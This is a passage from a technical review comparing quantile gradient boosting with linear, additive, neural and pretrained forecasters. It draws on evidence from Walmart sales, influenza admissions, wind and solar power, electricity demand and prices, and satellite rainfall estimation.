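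**Validation.** Splitting rows at random into training and test sets is worse for pooled data than for a single series. If tea sales on March 8 are in the training set and coffee sales on March 8 are in the test set, the trees can learn that March 8 was a busy day. Lainder and Wolfinger (2022), in *Forecasting with gradient boosted trees*, warn that the flexibility of boosted trees makes them prone to this kind of leakage. The test period should therefore come after the training period for every series. Rows whose forecast date is in the training period but whose outcome falls in the test period must also be removed from the training set.

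One test window isn't enough either. Nasios and Vogklis used three: the last 28 days, the 28 days before those, and the same season a year earlier. One LightGBM model's error was 0.470 on the first window, 0.671 on the second and 0.661 on the third, so a team using only the first would have been far too optimistic. (As printed, the training days for the first window overlap the test days. This is probably a misprint, but if not, it would help explain the low error.) Their final blend averaged 0.549 over the three windows, close to its competition score of 0.552.

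### Walmart's sales: the M5 competition

The M5 competition ran on Kaggle from March to June 2020, with one track for point forecasts and one for uncertainty. Entrants in the uncertainty track forecast nine quantiles, from the 0.5% level to the 99.5% level, for 42,840 series (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2021, *The M5 uncertainty competition*). Of these, 30,490 each covered the daily sales of one product in one store. The rest were totals at eleven higher levels, up to all of Walmart's sales in the data.

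The score is the pinball loss with two adjustments. The organisers divided each series' loss by its average past day-to-day change, so that large series wouldn't dominate. They then weighted the series by recent revenue and averaged over the quantiles and the twelve levels.

Lainder and Wolfinger won with LightGBM, trained on the pinball loss. They scored 0.154, against 0.159 for the runner-up and 0.162 for de Rezende, Egert and colleagues, who placed sixth of 909 teams and reported these scores in *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (2021). Instead of trees, the sixth-placed entry combined exponential smoothing (a classical method that averages past sales with more weight on recent days), a negative binomial distribution for the counts, and multipliers for seasons and holidays.

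They also report their margins over the organisers' benchmarks, which included automatic exponential smoothing and ARIMA, another classical time-series method. Calculated from those margins, the average scores of these two benchmarks were both about 0.205, so the winner's score was about 25% lower.

The margins differ greatly by level, as the table shows for the sixth-placed entry. The table's last column gives the scores of a much cruder method that takes the quantiles of all past sales on the same weekday (Kolassa, 2021, *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*).

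| Level | Series | Sixth-placed entry | Margin over exponential smoothing | Margin over ARIMA | Past quantiles by weekday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sales | 1 | 0.081 | 42% | 49% | 0.507 |
| Store | 10 | 0.119 | 30% | 27% | 0.473 |
| Store and department | 70 | 0.175 | 15% | 13% | 0.439 |
| Product | 3,049 | 0.304 | 2% | 6% | 0.378 |
| Product and state | 9,147 | 0.274 | 7% | 8% | 0.334 |
| Product and store | 30,490 | 0.264 | 12% | 13% | 0.310 |

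The sixth-placed entry had the best score at the product-store level, so the winner's margin over exponential smoothing there was at most 12%. LightGBM's 25% overall advantage must therefore come mostly from the totals.

Total sales are smooth and have strong weekly and yearly patterns that a good model can exploit. A single product in a single store often sells nothing all day, which leaves much less pattern to exploit. Kolassa found that his crude quantiles were very poor for total sales but competitive with the top 50 entries at the product-store level, the level that matters for restocking shelves. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2022) reviewed their own predictions for the competition in *Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M5 competition* and also concluded that simple methods fitted to each series may still be competitive for fine-grained sales and in the tails.

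The third-placed team, Nasios and Vogklis, made point forecasts with a blend of LightGBM and neural networks and multiplied them by fixed factors to get the quantiles. For total sales, the factors put the 95% interval at 7.8% either side of the median. For a single product in a single store, the interval ran from about 6% to 355% of the median. At that level, though, the team gave this method only a fifth of the weight and gave the rest to quantiles of each product's own past sales.

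### Why trees dominated, and how much was due to the trees

Four of the top five entries in the uncertainty track used LightGBM, according to *A Statistics and Deep Learning Hybrid Method for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2021). The fourth-placed entry used a recurrent neural network instead.

Januschowski and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, had expected neural networks to do better. They attribute the result largely to convenience. LightGBM trains fast and works well with its default settings, and none of the top teams reported changing its code, so they could spend their time on inputs, validation and combining models. LightGBM also includes the Tweedie loss, which suits data with many zeros and was used by many entrants in the point track.

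In tests at the product-store level, the accuracy of DeepAR, a pooled neural forecaster from Amazon, depended heavily on its output distribution. Its average quantile loss was 0.440 with the default, the bell-shaped Student's t, and 0.347 with a negative binomial, which suits counts. The winning tree-based entry scored 0.336, which is 24% lower than DeepAR's loss with the default setting but only 3% lower than its loss with the negative binomial.

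Quantile boosting was not essential either. Januschowski and colleagues took the point forecasts of the winner of the point-forecast track, grouped past cases with similar forecasts, and read the quantiles off the outcomes in each group. At the product-store level this scored 0.356, better than two of the top five entries in the uncertainty track. The method was weaker in the upper tail, where its loss at the 99.5% level was 57% higher than that of the uncertainty track's winner, compared with 4% higher at the median. This fits the idea that a tail needs its own trees when the spread varies from product to product, though some of the difference may come from the underlying models.

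The competition doesn't separate the effect of trees from the effect of pooling, since the LightGBM entries used both and the organisers' benchmarks used neither. Bojer and Meldgaard's review of six earlier Kaggle contests, *Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, found that ensembles trained across series tended to beat models fitted to one series at a time. Measuring what the trees add would require comparing them with a pooled linear model given the same data and inputs.

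Long and colleagues made nearly that comparison on daily sales from a large Indonesian e-commerce company. They forecast the 10% and 90% quantiles of 17,926 series for the next 28 days. For most models, they forecast total sales for a group of near-identical products, such as all versions of one phone, and divided the total among the versions by past share. They then assumed a negative binomial distribution whose variance matched past sales. The point forecast came from pooled least squares or LightGBM, with the previous 100 days of sales as inputs. They also trained LightGBM directly on the individual products with the pinball loss.

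The series fall into four kinds. Smooth products sell on most days in steady amounts, while erratic products sell on most days but in varying amounts. Intermittent products sell rarely and in steady amounts, and lumpy products sell rarely and in varying amounts. The table gives the scaled pinball loss.

| Model | Smooth | Erratic | Lumpy | Intermittent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles of past sales | 0.229 | 0.238 | 0.219 | 0.180 |
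| Pooled linear regression, negative binomial | 0.214 | 0.225 | 0.212 | 0.174 |
| Best of 14 LightGBM versions, negative binomial | 0.213 | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.177 |
| LightGBM trained on the pinball loss | 0.196 | 0.207 | 0.203 | 0.174 |

With the same inputs and the same assumed distribution, trees and pooled linear regression perform almost equally well, even though the LightGBM row uses the best version for each kind of product, chosen after seeing the results. Training directly on quantiles reduces the loss by 8% for products that sell often, by 4% for lumpy ones and not at all for intermittent ones. About 96% of the daily sales figures for intermittent products are zero, so for a typical one both the 10% and the 90% quantile are zero.

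This doesn't establish that linear models are better. The only inputs were past sales, so the trees had no prices or promotions to combine with other inputs. The shared distribution also sets the spread from past data, which hides differences between the models. The direct version differs from the pooled regression in at least three ways, since it uses trees, the pinball loss and product-level data. Long and colleagues didn't include linear quantile regression on the same product-level data, which would have shown how much the trees contributed.

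The direct version was also slow to train, because it needs a model for each quantile level and each day ahead. Training it on the erratic series took about 87 hours, compared with just over a minute for the pooled regression.

Walmart may be an easy case for simple methods. Kolassa notes that it relies on steady low prices, while most retailers run many promotions of different kinds. Interactions should matter most during promotions. But he doubts that small gains in accuracy change stock levels much. At one European retailer, only 168 of 929 products could be ordered one unit at a time, and the most common pack size was 12. If a shop must order in packs of 12, forecasts of 4 and 6 lead to the same order.

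Simple methods are also hard to beat. Kolassa notes that only 7.5% of teams in the M5 point track beat exponential smoothing forecasts made for each product and added up. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) reports that exponential smoothing was 0.57% more accurate than a LightGBM ensemble on Walmart's sales when every series counted equally. The competition itself gave more weight to products with higher revenue. LightGBM did well again in the VN1 competition of 2024, but Foresight, a forecasting magazine, reports that surprisingly few participants beat a forecast of no change. Together, the evidence suggests that skilled teams gain accuracy from boosted trees but the average team doesn't.

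### Influenza admissions: Flusion

Russell Wolfinger, one of the M5 winners, also worked on Flusion, the influenza forecasting system that Ray and colleagues built for the 2023/24 season. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs a forecasting challenge called FluSight, and every Wednesday that season, teams submitted 23 quantiles of weekly flu hospital admissions in each state for the current week and the next three.

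Training data was scarce. Hospitals did not start reporting to the system the CDC used until 2020, and the pandemic kept flu very low for the first two years. When the season began, the data covered only one normal flu season.

Ray and colleagues added two older data sources. One measures flu admissions at selected hospitals, and the other estimates the share of doctor's visits due to flu. Because neither has the same units as the target, they converted the target to admissions per 100,000 people, took fourth roots of all three, then divided each series by its own 95th percentile and subtracted its mean. The older sources went into the table as extra rows, each with its own past values as inputs and its own later change as the outcome. A 2015 flu wave in Ohio's doctor's visits can therefore help train the model that forecasts Ohio's admissions in 2024. The inputs don't include current admissions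 in neighbouring states or current readings from the other two sources, so pooling shares only the typical shape of an epidemic.

The main component was quantile boosting with 114 inputs. Of these, 65 were yes/no columns for the location. The others included the week of the season, the distance from Christmas, the horizon, and the recent level, slope and curvature of the series. For each quantile level, Ray and colleagues trained 100 LightGBM models on random samples of 70% of the seasons and took the median of their forecasts. They trained 2,300 models a week, all with default settings. Sampling whole seasons rather than rows was sensible because states' epidemics rise and fall together.

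Flusion averaged these forecasts with those of a linear autoregression and a second boosted model that lacked the inputs for the recent level. The autoregression predicted admissions from their values in the previous eight weeks and a Christmas indicator. It used the same coefficients for all states and assumed normal errors, with a separate spread for each state.

Flusion came first, with a mean WIS of 29.6 admissions against 35.5 for the CDC's own combination of the submitted forecasts, which is normally hard to beat. Its intervals were slightly too wide, covering 58% of outcomes at the 50% level and 97% at the 95% level. It did badly in places that had a second peak in late winter, such as New York and Michigan, where it forecast a continued decline.

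Ray and colleagues then reran the season's forecasts with parts of the system removed. The training data column describes the past data each model learned from.

| Model | Training data | Mean WIS | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting averaged with the autoregression | as below | 29.9 | 57.0% | 95.8% |
| Quantile boosting | all locations, three sources | 30.3 | 52.9% | 94.7% |
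| Quantile boosting without recent levels | all locations, three sources | 33.9 | 52.3% | 94.4% |
| Quantile boosting, one model per location | one location, three sources | 37.8 | 32.7% | 89.1% |
| Linear autoregression | all locations, target only | 39.5 | 48.5% | 91.7% |
| Quantile boosting, target only | all locations, target only | 41.5 | 36.1% | 83.8% |
| Baseline (flat forecast from the last value) | one location, target only | 48.5 | 28.2% | 88.8% |

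Pooling accounts for most of the boosted model's success. Training on all locations lowered its WIS by 20%, and adding the two older sources lowered it by 27%. Calibration improved even more. Without the other sources, the trees' 50% intervals covered only 36% of outcomes, as we'd expect from flexible trees with very little data. Most other choices hardly mattered by comparison. Averaging in the autoregression lowered the WIS from 30.3 to 29.9, and dropping the fourth root raised it to 31.1. Ray and colleagues had corrected the older sources for changes in testing and reporting, but the model did better without the corrections, with a WIS of 29.1.

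When trained on the target data alone, the linear autoregression scored better than the trees (39.5 versus 41.5) and had much better coverage. Short histories would lead one to expect this, but it isn't a clean comparison of trees and linear models.

The autoregression assumes a normal distribution, so it needs just one estimate of spread per state to produce all 23 quantiles. The trees learn each quantile separately from the same limited data, as would a linear quantile regression. The two models also differ in their inputs and training weeks, since the trees' training data left out the summer and the autoregression's didn't. The sampling of seasons may also have hurt the trees. Each tree model was trained on 70% of the seasons, but there were only two, one of them unfinished, so 70% is 1.4 seasons. If the code rounds down, each model got one season, and about half of the 100 models were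 trained without a complete flu season. Ray and colleagues also kept the LightGBM defaults, though they might have chosen more conservative settings for a table this small.

The comparison at the top has a similar problem because the autoregression never trained on the older sources. The difference between 39.5 and 30.3 therefore reflects both the switch to trees and the extra data. I suspect the extra data accounts for most of the difference, since the trees did worse than the autoregression without it. Fitting a linear model to all three sources pooled together would have tested this.

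Some evidence does point to interactions. The inputs that the trees split on most often were the week of the season, the state's population, the latest value, the horizon and the distance from Christmas. A linear model can't easily use the week of the season, because the same level of flu means growth in November and decline in February. (Counting splits understates yes/no inputs, which offer only one threshold, so the low ranking of most location columns says less than it seems to.)

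These results all come from one season in one country. Ray and colleagues call for tests over more seasons and note that a model trained on ordinary winters might forecast poorly in a pandemic. They are somewhat reassured that a similar boosted model did well at forecasting COVID-19.

### Pretrained models

Pretrained forecasters extend pooling to series from many unrelated fields. Their developers train a large neural network once on all these series, and a user can then forecast a new series without training anything. Amazon's Chronos-2, which researchers have tried on electricity prices, works this way. Similar models exist for ordinary tables. Pretrained models are attractive to a shop with only 30 weeks of history because they have already been trained on other people's data.

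Boosted trees can't easily be pooled this widely. In the experiments with 101 public data sets described earlier, separate LightGBM models for each data set had a better CRPS than the best LightGBM model trained on all of them. The data sets had different inputs, such as house sizes in one and wind speeds in another, so a split that was useful for one didn't help with the others. Flusion's three sources had the same inputs on the same scale, so the trees could use every row. A neural network can in principle learn more general skills, such as recognising a trend or a seasonal pattern in any series.

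Comparisons between pretrained models and boosting depend heavily on the settings for the trees. In those same experiments, larger trees removed most of the neural network's lead in CRPS. Leakage is also a problem, because Walmart's sales and past flu seasons are public, and a network pretrained on a large collection of public series may have been trained on the outcomes it is supposed to forecast. A fair test therefore uses only outcomes from after the developers stopped collecting pretraining data.

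## Evidence from wind, electricity demand and electricity prices

Energy forecasters have compared trees with smoother models for more than a decade, often in open competitions where all teams get the same data and are ranked by pinball loss. But the rankings depend as much on the teams' skill as on their methods, so a skilled team can win with an ordinary method.

### The 2014 competition

*Probabilistic energy forecasting* (Hong, Pinson and colleagues) reports that the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition drew 581 participants from 61 countries. The competition had separate tracks for wind power, solar power, electricity demand and electricity prices. *Winners Announced for Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014* (Hong, 2015) lists the top five teams in each track.

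Boosted trees won the GEFCom2014 wind track. Landry, Erlinger and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic gradient boosting machines for GEFCom2014 wind forecasting*, fitted a separate model for each of 99 quantile levels in each wind zone. They smoothed the most important input to allow for errors in the weather forecast, and used two layers of models so that each farm's forecast could draw on information about correlated farms. Nagy, Barta and colleagues (2016), in *GEFCom2014*, came second by combining a quantile regression forest with a stack of random forests and boosted trees, then correcting the quantiles with isotonic regression. The same team came second in solar. The solar winners, Jing Huang and Matthew Perry, also relied on boosted trees, according to *A Hybrid Strategy for Probabilistic Forecasting and Trading of Aggregated Wind-Solar Power* (2025).

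A team from the French utility EDF won both the demand and the price tracks with additive models. Gaillard, Goude and Nédellec (2015), in *Probabilistic load and price forecasting*, describe a method they call quantGAM:

1. Fit an additive model to the average outcome.
2. Fit another additive model to the squared errors, which gives a predicted variance.
3. For each quantile level, fit a linear quantile regression with the predicted mean and variance as its only inputs.

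Step 3 needs only three coefficients per level, or 297 for all 99 levels. The curves are fitted to every observation, and the sparse data in the tails only have to determine those three coefficients. Runners-up Katarzyna Maciejowska and Jakub Nowotarski used quantile regression averaging for prices.

The EDF team also combined many models for prices, including random forests and boosted trees, so the price result is not a clear win over trees. Trees didn't take all the top places in the wind track either. Dantas and Browell (2025), in *Seamless short- to mid-term probabilistic wind power forecasting*, classify the methods of the third- and fifth-placed wind teams as analogue forecasting, which looks up past days with similar weather.

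### Why wind suits trees better than prices do

A wind turbine produces nothing in light wind. Its output then rises steeply with wind speed until it reaches a constant maximum. Suppose a farm starts at 3 m/s and reaches full power at 12 m/s, with output following the cube of the wind speed in between, and the wind forecast has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s. Real turbines shut down in storms, but in this example more wind never lowers output, so each quantile of output is the output at the same quantile of wind speed.

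| Forecast wind speed | 10% quantile of output | Median | 90% quantile | Width of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0% of capacity | 6% | 18% | 18 points |
| 9 m/s | 19% | 41% | 75% | 56 points |
| 12 m/s | 59% | 100% | 100% | 41 points |
| 15 m/s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

A straight line in wind speed fits none of these columns and would forecast negative output on calm days and more than full power on windy ones. Trees fit the flat ends of the curve exactly, and they never need to extrapolate because output stays between zero and capacity. An additive model can also follow the curve, so the trees' remaining advantage must come from interactions, such as a wind direction that puts some turbines in the wake of others.

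Demand changes gradually with temperature, which an additive model captures with one smooth curve. The EDF team had to forecast demand up to a month ahead, when the temperature is unknown, so they first forecast temperature with the same method. Each hour has only one price per day, so three years of data give about 1,100 cases per hour, with about 11 above the 99% quantile. Prices can also rise above any in the training data. These features of demand and prices would explain the 2014 results, but the competition didn't test this explanation.

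### Mixing trees with smooth and linear models

In 2020 the European Energy Markets conference ran a contest to forecast next-day wind power in Sweden's four electricity price regions. Entrants received a year of data and forecast six two-month periods, getting the outcomes for each before forecasting the next. *Quantile Combination for the EEM20 Wind Power Forecasting Competition* (Browell, Gilbert and colleagues) describes the entry that finished second.

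They trained two models for each region and each of nine quantile levels. One was quantile boosting with 1,000 trees and at least 30 cases per leaf. The other was an additive quantile model, which they also fitted by boosting. The trees did better in the middle of the distribution and the additive model did better towards the tails. So the team gave each level its own weight w:

$$q_\tau=w_\tau\,q_\tau^{\text{trees}}+(1-w_\tau)\,q_\tau^{\text{additive}}.$$

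The tail result makes sense because a leaf of 30 cases has only about three outcomes below its 10% quantile, whereas a smooth curve uses cases from across the whole range of wind speeds.

In cross-validation, the mix beat both models in all four regions, but the team chose the weights on the same cross-validation results, which weakens this evidence. If weights of 0 and 1 were among the options, the mix couldn't have lost to either model. The gain is probably still real, because a single weight per region and level leaves little room for overfitting with thousands of hourly cases.

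Averaging the forecasts of two models should reduce the loss, because near the true quantile the extra loss from a small error grows with the square of the error. If the two forecasts have errors of equal size with correlation ρ, averaging them multiplies the extra loss by (1+ρ)/2. The extra loss halves if the errors are independent, but falls by only 10% if their correlation is 0.8. Averaging therefore works best with models that make different mistakes, such as a step function and a smooth curve. The reduction applies only to the extra loss, and most of the loss in a wind forecast comes from weather that no model could have predicted.

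The competition's scores support this. The winning team, whose method included a search for similar past weather, had an average pinball loss of 44.9, against 47.9 for Browell and colleagues and 51.5 for the third team. After the contest, a weighted mix of the top two entries scored 44.4, though it had the lowest loss in only three of the six periods.

Sweden was also building wind farms quickly, and trees can't forecast output above the highest level in their training data. The team therefore divided each region's output by its installed capacity before fitting the models. The official list showed some large farms reaching full capacity earlier than they did. In one region, correcting the list by hand lowered the estimated capacity by 5% on average and cut the pinball loss by 10%. By comparison, the gap between first and second place in the contest was 6%.

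A live contest in 2024 produced a different kind of mix. Browell, van der Meer and colleagues (2025), in *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024*, organised it. Every morning for three months, teams forecast nine quantiles of the next day's output from the Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm and the solar panels of East England, about 3.6 gigawatts in all. Because the outcomes didn't exist yet, leakage was impossible. The winning team, SVK, put linear quantile regression on top of its trees:

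1. Train CatBoost models separately for wind and solar, and separately on each of three weather forecasts. Each model predicts all nine quantiles jointly.
2. Cap the forecasts at the capacity actually available.
3. For each quantile level, fit a linear quantile regression whose inputs are all 27 forecasts from the three CatBoost models.
4. Add the wind and solar forecasts level by level.

The linear layer weights the weather forecasts and recalibrates the trees' quantiles. Step 4 adds the wind and solar quantiles, which is wrong in principle. If wind and solar errors were independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 300 and 400 megawatts, adding their 90% quantiles would put the total's 90% quantile 897 megawatts above its average, when the correct figure is 641. SVK adjusted for the correlation but found that the adjustment barely helped.

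SVK scored 22.18 megawatt-hours, against 23.18 for the runner-up. It tuned only the number of trees and left the other settings at their defaults. In SVK's own tests on 2023 data, adding the third weather forecast improved the score by 8%, about twice the margin of victory. The third-placed team, with 24.64, used no trees and instead fed the output of its own AI weather models into neural networks. The fourth-placed team, the best student entry, used boosted trees and only the data the organisers supplied.

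Boosted trees were common among the top teams, but most of the other teams used them too, so the choice of algorithm can't explain much of the ranking. The organisers attribute the differences to implementation. For example, the better teams selected inputs by testing them on validation data, while lower-ranked teams selected them by exploring the data beforehand.

A month before the contest, a fault in Hornsea's export cable cut the wind farm's maximum output. The organisers' benchmark ignored the fault and did extremely badly. Trees trained on data from before the fault keep forecasting normal output, so forecasters have to impose the new limit themselves. Teams with a separate wind model could cap its forecasts, while teams that forecast wind and solar together found it harder to adapt.

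### Wind power from many weather forecasts

*Sequential Methods for Error Correction of Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasts* (Jørgensen, Møller and colleagues, 2025) uses an ensemble of 51 forecasts for Denmark, made by running weather models from slightly different starting conditions. A commercial provider had already converted these forecasts from weather to power. That conversion should help linear models, because the inputs already account for the flat parts of the power curve. Even so, quantile boosting beat standard linear quantile regression and a quantile regression forest on every measure.

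A linear model that was continually updated was much harder to beat. It was trained on the most recent 5,000 hours, about seven months, and the oldest hour was dropped whenever a new one arrived. At each update, the simplex method can start from the previous solution and often reaches the new one in a step or two. The table shows the average quantile loss from March to October 2024 relative to the raw ensemble, so lower is better.

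| Area | Quantile boosting | Updating linear model | Updating linear model on neural-network inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Denmark, offshore | 0.905 | 0.841 | 0.845 |
| West Denmark, onshore | 0.816 | 0.959 | 0.806 |
| East Denmark, offshore | 0.788 | 0.844 | 0.811 |
| East Denmark, onshore | 0.496 | 0.534 | 0.523 |

Boosting beat the updating linear model in three of the four areas. On CRPS, however, boosting scored almost the same as the linear model in East Denmark, at 0.911 against 0.908 offshore and 0.574 against 0.576 onshore. Quantile loss is probably the better measure here, because the CRPS calculation treated 13 unevenly spaced quantiles as equally likely outcomes. The boosted model also used only 50 trees of depth 3, and Jørgensen and colleagues report no tuning. A tuned model that was retrained every week might have done better.

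The same study shows how a linear model can fail. The updating model was fitted to a window of only 192 hours, which could cover only a calm spell. When the wind then picked up, the model's forecasts reached 10 or even 100 times the actual output. Trees can't produce such errors because they don't extrapolate.

Bruninx and colleagues compared several ways of producing forecast distributions from tree models, using five weather forecasts for nine Belgian offshore wind farms. They trained the models on data from 2021 to 2023 and tested them on 2024. The errors below are percentages of each farm's capacity, averaged over the farms.

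| Method | Absolute error of the median | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile boosting with a conformal correction | 8.2% | 5.7% |
| Boosted mean and spread of a normal distribution | 8.5% | 6.0% |
| Diffusion model built from boosted trees | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| Gaussian process (no trees) | 8.4% | 6.3% |

The diffusion model learns to turn random noise into plausible outcomes, and the forecaster estimates quantiles from 50 simulated outcomes. The model was slightly more accurate than quantile boosting, but took more than twice as long to train and thousands of times as long to produce each forecast. The method that assumed a normal distribution did worst of the tree methods because the distribution of power output is skewed near zero and near capacity. On calm days its intervals included negative output.

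All of these differences are small next to the effect of the inputs. Using all five weather forecasts cut the diffusion model's error by 17% compared with its average error with a single forecast. The study didn't include a linear quantile model, so it can't show whether such a model would have gained as much from the extra forecasts.

Trees given only one weather forecast also cannot account for how much the ensemble runs disagree. If the forecast wind speed is 9 m/s on two days, they predict the same quantiles for both, even if the runs all agree on one day and range from 5 to 13 m/s on the other.

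Dantas and Browell deal with this by separating two sources of uncertainty. They train quantile boosting on weather data that are close to what actually happened, so its spread measures only the uncertainty in converting weather to power. Then they run each of 50 ensemble forecasts through the trees. Each run gives a median and two quartiles, which become a normal distribution with standard deviation

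$$\sigma=\lambda_0+\lambda_1\,(q_{0.75}-q_{0.25}).$$

They average the 50 distributions and recalibrate the result with two more parameters. The trees never have to estimate an extreme quantile, because the tails come from the normal curves and the differences among the runs.

One study tested the method on 73 British wind farms, with forecasts from 6 to 162 hours ahead. Converting weather to power was the larger source of uncertainty at short lead times, and the weather forecast was the larger source at long ones. The weather forecast became the larger source at shorter lead times for offshore farms than for onshore ones. Using a single weather forecast instead of an ensemble therefore harms power forecasts less for tomorrow than for next week, although the ensemble also improved short-range forecasts when the weather was unusually uncertain.

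### One household or a thousand

Whether a forecaster needs quantile regression can depend on how many customers the forecast covers. Ben Taieb and colleagues tested this on the Irish smart meter data by comparing an additive model that learns 21 quantiles directly with a similar one that learns only the mean and variance of a normal distribution. Their method boosts smooth terms rather than trees, so the study doesn't test trees.

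They trained on the first 12 months of half-hourly readings and forecast up to a day ahead over the following five months, both for 1,000 single households and for 100 totals, each the sum of 1,000 randomly chosen households. Learning the quantiles directly gave a better CRPS than using a normal distribution for single households, but a worse one for the totals.

A household's demand is low most of the time and jumps when someone switches on an oven or a kettle. A normal distribution fits this pattern poorly, even after a square-root transformation, and its forecasts for single households were too narrow. The jumps average out in the total demand of many households. If households were independent, the spread of a 1,000-household total relative to its average would be about 32 times smaller than for one household, and its distribution would be close to normal. The normal model then has the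 advantage of needing two fitted functions instead of 21.

The quantile model's distributions for the demand totals were too wide, and the boosting settings may have contributed. Ben Taieb and colleagues scaled demand so that its maximum was 1, used a learning rate of 0.3 and allowed at most 200 steps. At the 99% level, a group whose forecasts are all too high has a gradient of −0.01, so each step lowers them by about 0.003, or 0.6 after 200 steps. If boosting started from the overall 99% quantile, a drop of 0.6 might be too small for the quietest hours of the night.

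Recent demand helped forecast single households only for the first few hours ahead. Beyond that, the quantile model was barely better than the quantiles of past demand at the same time of day. The same was true of erratic single products at Walmart. For the totals, the methods that ignored recent demand did much worse.

### Prices

Few studies directly test quantile boosting against linear quantile models on recent European prices. In the French price study, both methods had coverage below the nominal level. More recent work has mostly tested forests, lasso models and neural networks.

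Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, forecast the price for every hour of 2025 in Britain's day-ahead auction. Their benchmark was a lasso model with many past prices as inputs. They trained it on three windows of different lengths and used quantile regression averaging to turn its forecasts into quantiles. They compared this benchmark with a quantile regression forest and a recurrent neural network, which reads the day's prices in sequence. Prices exceeded £200 per megawatt-hour in 52 hours of the year. The table shows how often each model's 90% interval contained the price in those hours.

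| Model | Coverage above £200 |
|---|---|
| Lasso with quantile regression averaging | 6% |
| Neural network | 12% |
| Neural network with a rolling conformal correction | 19% |
| Quantile regression forest | 71% |
| Combination of the three models | 65% |

The lasso model covered about 3 of the 52 hours, yet its overall coverage was 89.3%, the closest to 90% of any model. The forest does well because earlier spikes in its leaves enter the forecast when similar conditions return. This worked in Britain partly because 2024 had already included 30 hours above £200.

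Because high prices define these hours, the table is better for comparing models than for judging any one of them. A forest with needlessly high upper quantiles would score well in it. The evidence for the combination is stronger because it also did well over all hours, with a CRPS of £5.14, 21.2% lower than the lasso benchmark's. Agrawal and O'Sullivan combined the models by quantile regression averaging, so a linear quantile model again produced the final forecasts, with a tree model's forecasts among its inputs. Leaving out the lasso forecasts reduced the improvement to 19.8% and didn't change the results for spikes.

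The benchmark did worse partly because it had fewer inputs. It had past prices, demand and renewable forecasts and the day of the week, while the forest also had gas and carbon prices, outage notices and measures of spare capacity. The study didn't test boosted trees. Their leaves don't keep past outcomes as a forest's do, so the forest's success with spikes may not carry over to them.

*Conformal Prediction for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) includes LightGBM, alongside a lasso autoregression, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour method, on Irish prices. According to Agrawal and O'Sullivan's review, the best interval score for day-ahead prices was 38.37, from an average of quantile regression and conformal intervals. The best single conformal methods scored 38.43 and 38.55. These differences are too small to show which method is better.

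The same review reports two British comparisons with recurrent neural networks. In one, LightGBM's average absolute error was 36% lower than the network's on prices from 2023 to 2025. In the other, lasso quantile regression had a CRPS 35% lower than the network's in 2022. The two studies used different years and scores, so the similar margins don't show whether trees or the lasso forecast better.

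There is better evidence for boosted quantiles from India. *Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (Pratap, 2026) forecasts prices in the country's auction for renewable power over 257 days of 2026. The market capped prices at 10,000 rupees per megawatt-hour, and about 26% of the 15-minute blocks cleared at or almost at the cap. If a block has a 30% chance of reaching the cap, every quantile above the 70% level equals the cap. Trees can learn this flat limit, while a linear model's forecasts exceed it unless the forecaster caps them.

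Pratap trained nine LightGBM quantile models on the logarithm of the price, with 49 inputs drawn from the calendar and past prices in three related markets. The system then shifts each predicted quantile by the matching quantile of its errors over the previous 30 days. A second version has 97 inputs and gives recent data more weight. Pratap compared them with Chronos-2, a pretrained forecaster that received only past prices from a single market and no extra training.

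| Model | Absolute error | Pinball loss | Coverage of 80% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, 49 inputs | 397.9 | 171.6 | 81.2% | 1,395 |
| LightGBM, 97 inputs | 395.5 | 192.0 | 83.2% | 3,566 |
| Chronos-2 | 583.3 | 234.2 | 78.3% | 1,596 |

LightGBM's pinball loss was 27% lower than that of Chronos-2, with narrower intervals and better coverage. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the inputs. Chronos-2 can accept additional inputs, and without them it was barely more accurate than repeating yesterday's prices, which had an error of 589.1. The two LightGBM versions had almost the same absolute error, but the one with more inputs had intervals more than 2.5 times as wide and a clearly worse pinball loss.

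Calibration was uneven here too. In the 464 blocks with prices below 1,000 rupees, the smaller model's 80% intervals covered only 64% of outcomes, although these blocks are again defined by the outcome. Pratap then tried two newer LightGBM systems on a harder stretch of prices from late October. One used hand-written rules to combine quantiles into a single price forecast, with a different mix at different times of day. Over the first four days its error was lower than the simpler system's, 789 against 828, but after 21 days it was higher, 824 against 716.

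## Evidence from weather, water, air quality and the economy

Few of the energy studies gave quantile boosting and linear quantile regression the same inputs. Studies of rain, rivers and air pollution have done so several times, with several hundred to tens of thousands of training cases. Economists who forecast recessions have only a couple of hundred quarters of data.

### Rainfall between the gauges

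Rain gauges are accurate but sparse, while satellites cover the whole country but measure rain less well. Papacharalampous, Tyralis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty estimation of machine learning spatial precipitation predictions from satellite data*, combined the two to predict monthly rainfall at places without a gauge. (This is prediction in space rather than in time, but the models work the same way.)

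The data cover 1,421 gauges in the contiguous United States from 2001 to 2015, a total of 91,623 gauge-months. The 17 inputs are the gauge's elevation, rainfall estimates from two satellite products at each product's four nearest grid points, and the distances to those eight points. The researchers predicted nine quantiles, from 2.5% to 97.5%, and added up the pinball losses across them.

| Method | Reduction in loss compared with linear quantile regression |
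|---|---|
| Quantile boosting, LightGBM | 11.1% |
| Quantile regression forest | 8.0% |
| Generalized random forest | 7.4% |
| Quantile boosting, gbm | 4.6% |
| Neural network | 1.7% |

(Generalized random forests, like distributional ones, look for splits that separate different distributions.)

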